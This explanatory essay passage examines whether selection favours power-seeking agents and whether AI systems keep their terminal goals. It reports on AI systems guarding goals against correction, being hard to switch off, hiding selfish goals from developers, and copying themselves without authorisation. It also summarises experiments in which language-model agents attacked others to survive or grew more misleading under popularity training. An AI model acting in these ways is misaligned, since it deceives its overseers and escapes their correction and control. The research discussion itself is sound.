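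The speed of light has a stronger effect on growth. A civilisation expanding in all directions at a fixed speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started, so its resources can't keep growing at 5 per cent a year. After t years their growth rate is at most about 3/t, which is 1 per cent after 300 years and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

This changes both when an agent should start building and how fast it then falls behind. An agent that values every home equally and has a discount rate of 0.1 per cent should start after about 3,000 years, because the return then no longer makes up for the delay. If it spends a tenth of its return from then on, the ratio of a power-maximiser's resources to its own grows with t^0.3 instead of exponentially. After three billion years, the power-maximiser would have about 63 times as much. At a steady 5 per cent return, it would have reached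 that lead in about 830 years.

### Keeping power-maximisers from arising

If power-maximisers have an advantage that nobody else will copy, the remaining option is to stop them from appearing or growing. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with such values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, military power and technological development. He thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this.

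Such rules would be easiest to enforce while power-maximisers were rare. A power-maximiser threatens the utilitarian, the paperclip-maker and the monk alike, and although they disagree about almost everything else, together they might have 99 per cent of the resources. But power-maximisers would be hard to recognise in time, because an agent that is waiting to pursue its goal behaves like one that wants only growth, and there may be no clear line between them. Carlsmith expects a steady pressure on agents to value useful things a little more for their own sake, so enforcers would face many partial cases rather than a few obvious ones.

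He compares the policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government strong enough to inspect every mind and stop every unauthorised probe could also stop anything else it disliked. It might become a tyranny, or something more like a medieval guild, which keeps newcomers out and slowly gets worse at its work. It would also have to foresee conflicts within its own ranks and keep its values steady without preventing people from learning and changing their minds.

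A world that restrained itself in this way could also meet aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that it would then probably lose or end up in an arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

The case for making such a sacrifice depends on how bad a world of power-maximisers would be. Carlsmith suspects it could be terrible, but he doesn't think it would have to be empty. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink one another, so they would be highly intelligent and would keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He finds it harder to believe that they would be kind to the weak, since kindness to those who can't return it brings no advantage in the competition.

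## Whether agents keep their terminal goals over time

An agent that puts off building homes for ten thousand years will build them only if it still wants them by then. If it copies itself in the meantime, the copies have to want homes too. The postponement reply therefore holds only if terminal goals last.

The chance of losing a goal also shortens the wait, just as the risk of theft does. An agent should start building once the return on its resources falls below its discount rate plus its yearly chance of losing the goal. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, the expanding civilisation would wait about 3,000 years, but only about 1,500 if it also had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing its goal.

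### Why an agent would guard its goal

The chess robot resists being edited to play checkers because it judges the edit by its current goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, make the same point about a paperclip-making AI that considers switching to thumbtacks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats protecting the goal and staying alive as a single drive, since both make it more likely that a future version of the agent will pursue the same goal.

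An agent can only refuse changes to its goals that it predicts. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent fixated on one goal will never choose an action that alters that goal, provided it is intelligent enough to predict the effect. Slow or accidental changes can still alter the goals of an agent that would refuse an openly proposed change.

### The timing problem

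*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. It distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. It assumes only means-rationality because Bostrom's theses are about agents that could have any goal.

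In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never failed to do what her goal required, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal.

Critics think Ronya made her mistake on Monday. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without keeping the goal. The critic argues that this makes her irrational when she decides, whatever she wants the next day.

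Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, except when the means is the goal itself. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it when it goes unachieved, so the agent never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means, and that Marian didn't take one, whether or not she later counts as failing.

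Philosophers also disagree about what rationality requires of someone with an end. On the "wide-scope" view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes, it is irrational to have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it without intending that means. A person can avoid this by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Marian drops the end. This supports Southan and his co-authors' argument, but only if she has already stopped wanting a blue wall when she decides about the button. If she still wants one then, she is irrational on this view.

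The two sides seem to have different agents in mind. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. During the first day it can also switch, without losing any time, to the goal of baking cakes, and from the next morning it could bake 30 a day. Whether it has a reason to refuse depends on how it scores the future:

| How the agent scores its plans | Score if it keeps the goal | Score if it switches |
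|---|---|---|
| Both days, by the goal it has now | 20 | 10 |
| Each day, by the goal it has that day | 20 | 40 |
| Today only, by the goal it has now | 10 | 10 |

Only an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal has a reason to refuse a change to that goal. An agent that judges each day by that day's goal would prefer a goal that is easy to achieve, and one that considers only today is indifferent to the change. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed to a similar formal result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, in which agents resist changes to their goals if they evaluate the future by their current goals.

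Southan replied that his argument also applies to agents that aren't short-sighted. An agent could look ahead using its present goal and still think that failing at the goal won't matter in a future where it no longer has that goal. Another reader objected that this describes a goal without any desire, like an employee telling her boss that her goal is to finish a report but that she has no wish to see it finished.

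This objection seems right about agents that care how things turn out. Southan accepted in the discussion that AI systems might well come to guard their goals, as people often do. He disputes the claim that every rational agent must do so, but he doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals. The postponement reply doesn't depend on that claim. Agents indifferent to changes in their goals would lose them sooner or later, without necessarily making any mistake, so the goals that lasted would belong mostly to agents that guard them.

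### Means that harden into ends

A goal can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll, the pigment that plants use to capture light, hardly ever change, because they came early and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would break too much. Other plant genes have evolved in ways that help to pass them on, so a biologist could describe the chlorophyll genes as the plant's terminal goal and the rest as means, although nothing else sets them apart. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. Children start with a few wants and find strategies for satisfying them. They come to value the strategies for their own sake, and then find further strategies to serve these new values.

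Ngo's view poses a difficulty for the postponement reply, which divides the future into a time for gathering resources and a time for spending them. On his view, an agent's values are still forming while it gathers. A home-builder that spent ten thousand years designing probes and weapons might come to care about them. It would then be a power-maximiser, even though no rival had displaced it.

Some of Ngo's readers thought he had overstated how often this happens. Many people work for years at jobs they never grow to love, and some love an activity the first time they try it. One reader pointed out that a person who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it does her no good, while a person who likes the taste doesn't need to believe it is healthy to keep eating it. The difference between means and ends still predicts what each of them will do.

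Another reader compared the process to a small research charity that hires lawyers and executives to help with its mission, grows into a huge corporation, and ends up pursuing profit and influence. The reader suggested that the founders should press a button that kept the organisation to its original purpose at no cost, if they had one. Ngo doubts that such a button exists. He thinks an agent can't create a new goal without making it partly terminal, just as a firm can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

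How far this applies to a very capable planner is unclear. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a taste for food helps an animal only if it misjudges what eating will do for it. An agent that could trace every step of a plan back to its goal would have less need to value the steps for their own sake. Nearly all the evidence for hardening comes from people and organisations, which can't do this reliably.

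### Goals that shift with the picture of the world

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. In her view, a mind does not divide neatly into values that stay fixed as it becomes more intelligent and beliefs that converge on the truth. She therefore rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the view that goals converge on a single point, which she treats as one reading of Land.

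One of her arguments is that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour. Suppose exactly one of two planets is habitable, and a ship can go to only one. One captain cares equally about homes on either planet and gives planet A a 20 per cent chance of being the habitable one. A second captain thinks the chances are even but cares four times as much about homes on planet B. Both multiply probability by value, find B four times as attractive, and go there. New evidence would change both captains' odds by the same factor, so they would keep making the same choices. If an observer can't separate beliefs from values in such a case, it is hard to be sure that learning changes only the beliefs.

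Her other main argument is about what a goal refers to. An agent states its goal in terms of the things it thinks exist, and better science can change its view of what exists. For example, suppose a founder wants two bells, several light years apart, to ring at the same moment. This instruction is clear in Newton's physics, but in Einstein's, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment, so the founder's successors have to choose a substitute. Two colonies could choose different substitutes while both believed they were being faithful to the founder.

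The goal of building homes for people could also change over time. Taylor observes that people who have thought hard about personal identity are more likely to accept that a perfect upload of a person is conscious. An agent that waits a thousand years before building homes will have to decide whether uploads are people, and its answer may completely change what it builds.

Taylor hasn't found a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new picture of the world. One reader said this failure is very weak evidence that no such way exists. Another complained that her thesis is of little use until someone can say how much intelligence affects values. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are nearly aligned, but admits she can't say exactly what question this guess answers. Her thesis also gives little support to the claim that agents end up without terminal goals, because an agent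 whose goal has shifted still has one.

### Rewriting a goal to influence others

An agent may also replace its goal on purpose, because doing so serves the old goal. Omohundro allowed for this when he suggested that an agent might add a visible taste for revenge to deter attackers. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a paperclip-maker that is ordered to care about ecosystems instead. It rewrites its goal because it works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing.

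An agent that wants paperclips can usually adopt a behaviour that produces more of them without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues argue that sometimes changing the goal is itself the useful behaviour, as when a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless its goal changes. As with the manager who likes to produce, changing the goal helps only if others can see at least part of it.

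Rewriting goals can also backfire. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If both have rewritten themselves to hate receiving less than $80, neither gets anything.

A series of sensible changes can also end in disaster for the original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 100 of each product, while giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' new standard, war is worth (100 + 100)/2 = 100 and giving in is worth (0 + 300)/2 = 150, so they give in. By the paperclip-maker's original standard, this is worse than war, because it leaves no paperclips instead of 100, and the paperclip-maker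 no longer wants any to exist.

The paperclip-maker could protect itself by building in a refusal to make any change that conflicts with its original goal. But the thumbtack-maker would then have less reason to trust it, and their alliance depends on trust. An agent could also rewrite its goal publicly and hide a program that would restore the old one later. Other agents would look for such programs, and so would the rewritten agent, because it would no longer want its old goal back. Miller and colleagues expect these searches to use resources, which makes rewriting less attractive.

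They think agents in a crowded and very competitive world might end up with almost the same goal, which mainly makes others treat them well. This comes close to the replacement claim, although the original AI in their paper's opening story still gives a small weight to paperclips and makes an enormous number of them. Alliances could preserve such remnants, because an agent gives up part of its goal in return for its partner adopting some of that goal. An agent that rapidly became the most powerful would probably not rewrite its goal, since it would have nobody to influence.

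### A model of copying

Over a long competition, goals have to survive being passed through many generations of copies. Suppose an agent without a certain goal makes G copies of itself each generation. Holding the goal lowers this by a share s, and each copy of a goal-holder loses the goal with probability u. In each generation the holders also find and remove a share d of the agents that have lost it. Apart from the new losers that errors add each time,

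holders multiply by G(1 − s)(1 − u)

losers multiply by G(1 − d)

If losers multiply faster than holders, they will eventually make up nearly the whole population, however few they were at first. The goal persists as more than a vanishing share only if

(1 − s)(1 − u) > 1 − d

With s at 1 per cent and u at one in a million, d must exceed about 1.0001 per cent. Nearly all of that policing offsets the growth that holders give up, and copying errors account for only 0.0001 of a percentage point.

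If agents that keep their terminal goals (holders) remove 1.1 per cent of those that have lost them (losers) each generation, there will be about one loser for every 1,000 holders in the long run. If they remove only 0.9 per cent, losers outnumber holders after about 6,800 generations. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* describes a case with no such policing, in which one AI loses its goal by accident. Losers then outnumber holders after about 920 generations. Making copying errors a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, would only delay this to about 2,300 generations.

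If holding the goal doesn't slow growth, however, the holders need to remove only slightly more than one in a million of the agents that have lost it each generation. Even if they removed none, half the population would still have the goal after about 690,000 generations. Shulman estimates that instructions to build homes might slow a probe by a trillionth, which puts his Eudaimonians close to this case. A goal that needs constant translation or protection would be closer to the case where s is 1 per cent.

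Policing also takes resources. If it uses a share k of the growth of agents that still have the goal, it is worth doing only if it removes more than roughly that share of those that have lost it. Agents that have lost the goal may be as hard to recognise as power-maximisers, so inspectors would probably have to read their code.

The model assumes so many copies that errors are bound to happen. If agents make a billion copies in all, and one copy in a trillion loses the goal, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that every copy keeps it. Very accurate copying can therefore preserve even a goal that puts agents at a competitive disadvantage, as long as no rival without the goal comes from somewhere else.

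### A competition that ends early

A head start can settle a contest before a small disadvantage matters. Suppose a group loses 1 per cent of its growth each generation to its goal, but starts with 32 times the resources of a rival that loses nothing. If the rival doubles every generation, it needs about 345 generations to catch up. By then it would have grown by a factor of about 10^104, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so both would run out of room long before. If the goal instead took a fifth of the group's growth, the rival would catch up in 16 generations.

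The winner of such a race could become a singleton. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. People die and their successors reinterpret what they wanted, but a digital agent can store an exact copy of itself and restore it whenever a later version drifts. An institution run by such agents could also restart a stored mind to ask how its values apply to a new case.

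Digital storage can also make accidental errors extremely rare. If each stored copy of an instruction has a one in a million chance of going wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies fails about three times in a trillion. With five copies the chance is about one in 10^17. A singleton that controlled most economic and military power could stop outsiders from building rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an institution is feasible, but that does not show that anyone will set one up.

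Majority voting doesn't help with the kind of change Taylor describes, because every copy can be perfect while the words in it no longer refer clearly to anything. Consulting a stored mind works better, but only partly solves the problem. A mind from the founding era would have to be taught new physics before it could rule on a question that depends on it, and learning might change its values too. Restoring agents from old copies raises a similar problem, because frequent resets discard some of what the agents have learned, while letting them learn for centuries gives their goals more time to change.

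Selection could also start again inside the singleton. Taylor points out that an AI searching through huge numbers of programs may find one that is a better agent than the system running the search and could take control of that system. A singleton aware of this danger could limit such searches, but it would miss whatever they might have discovered. The singleton's other parts can spread only with its approval, unless they can gather resources for themselves.

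Distant colonies can abandon the original goal long before anyone else finds out. If colonies founded new ones every 1,500 years, a line that abandoned the goal on one side of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide could go through more than 60 generations before a central authority on the other side heard of it. Every colony would therefore need its own police, but the police would be copies that could lose the goal too. Several independently built inspectors could check one another, but they would miss any flaw they all shared.

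Miller and colleagues suggest that even a secure singleton, such as an AI that quickly came to dominate the solar system, might expect to meet equals elsewhere and might treat life on Earth well to show them what kind of agent it was. If it met them, it would again have a reason to rewrite its goal.

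## What competition among AI systems has selected for so far, from 2023

Most of the agents discussed so far are hypothetical. Since 2023, researchers have also studied how competition affects real AI systems, especially language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. Some argue from evolutionary theory, while others have made models compete and measured the results.

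### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different systems. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked, so a new system resembles earlier ones even if they train it from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because customers prefer them and rivals imitate them. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where Chrome did so well against Internet Explorer that Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology.

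To illustrate the argument, he imagines companies giving AI agents jobs such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on how to do them. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Systems that are awkward to switch off will also last longer, because managers who must drop one of two systems will keep the one their daily operations depend on.

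Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, but he defines selfishness by behaviour. An AI system is selfish in this sense if its behaviour helps it to spread at the expense of others, whatever its goals. Similarly, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of its own, whether or not it intends to. A selfish system could be following a routine, valuing power as an end, or waiting to pursue something else. The less careful company's agent has the same goal as its rival, which is to run a marketing campaign. It lacks a scruple that its rival has, and Carlsmith counted that lack as a competitive advantage.

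### Dogs, potatoes and language models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or prevented from breeding. Many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 did not come from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders don't need to understand how their animals or plants work inside. Farmers bred potatoes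 long before anyone knew about DNA, although some new varieties turned out to be poisonous.

While people decide which AI systems to copy, a system's fitness depends on how useful it seems to them. Developers who noticed a system seeking power for itself would probably retrain or discard it. In this environment, a wish to be helpful could be the fittest terminal goal, and a system that aimed to maximise its power would do well only by hiding that goal.

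Technology also spreads differently from genes, because a company can take a useful idea from any competitor, whereas an animal inherits its genes mostly from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing makes AI development less like standard Darwinian evolution. It should also weaken selection on goals, because a developer can copy another's method for improving long-range planning without copying the goals of the first system that had the skill. The strategy-stealing assumption similarly supposes that agents can copy each other's strategies and keep their own goals, but here developers do the copying.

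Hendrycks would answer that competition prevents developers from breeding for safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines have become much safer despite competing hard. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Passengers care about crashes and hear about them, but market pressure can't correct a fault in an AI system as reliably if users never find out about it.

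Boudry and Friederich also doubt that very intelligent AIs would undergo blind selection after escaping human control, because they expect such AIs to plan their own development. This is convincing for a singleton, but if several AIs plan separately, none of them controls which one grows fastest. Hanson's colonists could also plan, and the fastest-moving ones still took the frontier.

### Who decides which systems spread

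*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting a standard.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses examples of breeding in current AI development. Developers produce variants of whole models, user prompts, and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. They keep the variants that do best on some test and make new ones from them, so the process selects for success on that test.

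Selection continues after a model is released. Müller and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can easily copy and change the model. Online platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention, attackers may favour versions that are good at hacking, and markets may reward the company that releases first over the one that is most careful. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, just as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks that breeders with different preferences make AI systems less likely to all end up alike. This counts against the replacement claim for now, because the systems that spread can serve many different purposes.

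Müller and colleagues also object that people have mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't make the organisms easier or harder to control. People select AI systems for intelligence, which could close the intelligence gap that makes human control possible. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and note that the program has no understanding of what it is. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about agents that understand their own situation.

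Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but disastrous failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, yet the system will fail about ten times in its first million uses.

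The same limit applies to hidden goals. If an AI behaves well until it can safely act on a hidden goal, a breeder is as likely to select it as an AI without that goal. The postponement reply therefore also works under domestication, but it is less reassuring there because the surviving goal could be to gain power.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that natural selection would produce such an agent. Each generation would have to become slightly more selfish and better at hiding it, and developers would have to miss this every time. They also point out that an agent has to be somewhat selfish already to have any reason to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

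### Systems that copy themselves

Both sides agree that selection would become dangerous if AI systems reproduced without human control. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and a 2026 experiment in which they exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They add that evolution did not produce this ability to self-copy, although the ability could allow evolution to begin.

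Attempts to remove such systems could select for ones that are harder to remove, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. Suppose each clean-up deletes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of the copies that are good at hiding. The ratio of hiders to ordinary copies grows fivefold each time, so hiders that start as one copy in a million become the majority after nine clean-ups. Boudry accepts this argument but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades.

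One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep the goals their developers gave them, at least at first. How long those goals lasted would depend on how much they slowed the systems' copying and how often the copies changed.

There is no agreed way to tell when an AI system is close to evolving by itself. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess the system around a model as well as the model itself. A model that can't copy itself might still be part of a set of programs that together store, change and restart it.

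### Language models in a survival game

An AI system might try to stay in existence because selection favored systems that do, because survival helps it achieve some other goal, or because it is imitating what people write about danger and death. Boudry doubts the second explanation, instrumental convergence. He writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

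In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models to control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source, and dies if its energy runs out. It can also share energy with a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The basic instructions explain these rules without giving the agent a goal.

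In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source to find. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and agents based on two Gemini models attacked in half. Agents based on the other five models never attacked, and those based on one of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They suggest that its earlier attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. The sample is too small to be strong evidence for this. Their reported averages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks without the added sentence and one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would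 still occur about 8 per cent of the time. A drop in attacks when the prompt mentions a game also seems at least as consistent with imitation as with a fixed goal.

Another test made agents choose between a task and survival. They had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. GPT-4o's agents always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the instructions said they would have to cross poison and soon die. Agents run by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, although with poison in the way they got only about half as far north as on the safe route. An agent that wanted only the treasure might also refuse to cross if it expected to die on the way, so a refusal doesn't show that an agent values survival for its own sake.

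In a version of the simulation with plenty of energy, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. But every agent used the same model and system prompt, so no lineage had a distinct terminal goal that selection could remove. The agents did differ in how much energy they saved before reproducing, but Masumori and Ikegami did not test whether offspring resembled their parents in this. They think the models learned ways of reasoning about survival from human writing. If so, natural selection helped produce the agents' behaviour, but by acting on the ancestors of the people who wrote the text rather than on the agents.

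### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how two small language models, Qwen and Llama, change when they are trained on an audience's choices. In the sales task, a model read a description of a real product and wrote two advertisements for it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose between the advertisements. El and Zou trained the first model on the advertisement that most customers preferred, and repeated this for 1,024 products. They did the same with election statements and social media posts.

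This procedure meets the requirements for selection because the messages vary, the audience chooses some of them, and training passes on whatever produced the chosen ones. In one of the two training methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows that method's results on topics that did not appear in training. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or the facts.

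| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

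Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales messages in 520 of 925 comparisons.

An advantage of this size would spread quickly. If sellers met in random pairs and the loser of each contest copied the winner, a type that wins 55.9 per cent of its contests would grow from 1 per cent of all sellers to 99 per cent in just under 80 rounds.

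But dishonesty can't have produced most of that advantage. Training raised Llama's share of misleading advertisements by about a third of a percentage point and its share of contests won by almost six points. Even if every additional misleading advertisement had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only about a third of a point of the gain, so the rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. With the other training method, Qwen's share of misleading advertisements rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but it won only 50.08 per cent of contests, so becoming less honest brought it almost nothing. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and also did better with the audience.

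The simulated customers also saw only the advertisements, not the product descriptions, so they couldn't punish a false claim. Customers who could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone would put some pressure on sellers to advertise accurately.

El and Zou show that training for popularity can weaken a restraint that developers wanted. This fits Hendrycks's prediction better than it fits the selection argument. They measured what the models wrote, not whether either model had honesty as a terminal goal. The training also didn't reward resources or survival, so the results give no sign that the models came to want them.

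### Goals that the experimenter keeps fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closer to reproduction. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Because the agents write code and are themselves code, an agent that is better at coding can also be better at producing successors.

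Müller and colleagues think that methods like this bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees, because which agents have offspring depends largely on their scores on two sets of problems that people chose. Selection acts on differences that the agents inherit, but an agent's goals could affect its number of offspring only by changing how well it solved the problems. Nobody gave some of the agents a separate terminal goal to see whether it would last, so the system doesn't show whether self-modifying agents protect arbitrary goals. Such protection is one of the observations that the 2026 essay said would count against its argument.

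Researchers who study power with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, also fix the goals in advance. In these experiments, agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless the researchers make their goals more alike. This supports the idea that agents with different terminal goals will want the same resources. The experiments can't show which goals would survive, because the agents keep the goals they were given and don't reproduce.

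### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice the amount given. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but an agent that takes without giving ends up with more than the others unless they refuse to give to it. Donors can refuse selectively because they have some information about how their partners behaved earlier.

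In one experiment, the best-performing half of the agents survived to the next generation. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which builds on this experiment, reports that cooperation and earnings in the original rose over ten generations when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and cooperation fell with GPT-4o.

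Selection may not have caused these changes. A language model that writes a new strategy might tend to make it more generous than the advice it received, whoever had survived. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central description of how traits evolve, separates the two effects. In a simple case like this one,

change in the average = (survivors' average − old average) + (new average − survivors' average)

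The first bracket is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect copying. Suppose agents give away 50 per cent of their units on average, the surviving half give 40 per cent, and the new agents who replace the others give 70 per cent. The new average is 55 per cent, so the change is

(40 − 50) + (55 − 40) = 5

Generosity has risen by 5 percentage points even though selection reduced it by 10. Vallinder and Hughes accept that they can't rule out this kind of effect.

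The agents' strategies could change from one generation to the next, but the instructions gave every agent the same goal of finishing with as many units as possible. Even if some agents had come to care more about fairness than about winning, their successors would have received the original goal, much as a singleton might restore its agents from stored copies.

### Selection that the agents don't know about

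*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes two changes that bring an experiment closer to the selection argument. One is a neutral condition, in which prompts pass from agent to agent without selection. If a trait changes there too, copying alone can explain that change. Any additional change under selection is evidence that selection had an effect.

The other change is that the agents don't know the rules of the market they are in. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best half would survive. An agent that knows this can adopt a winning strategy on purpose, whatever else it wants, and according to the postponement reply, far-sighted agents will do so. Like Spiegelman's RNA, an agent that doesn't know about the competition can't adapt to it deliberately, so selection has to work on what the agent was already inclined to do.

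The agents in this market inherit the text of their system prompts, which can state a terminal goal. An experimenter could therefore test the selection argument by adding a sentence to half of the prompts, such as an instruction to value building homes for its own sake, and tracking how often it appears in later generations. None of the earlier experiments with language models let a terminal goal vary between agents, pass to their successors and affect how many successors they had.

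Such a test would need many runs, because a sentence can disappear from a small population by chance. If half of the agents start with a sentence that doesn't affect survival, it will eventually disappear from half of the runs. The experimenter would also have to compare agents that know about the competition with agents that don't. If the sentence disappeared faster under selection only among agents that didn't know, the result would support the postponement reply. If it also disappeared faster among agents that knew and had every reason to wait, that would be evidence that merely holding the goal put them at a disadvantage.
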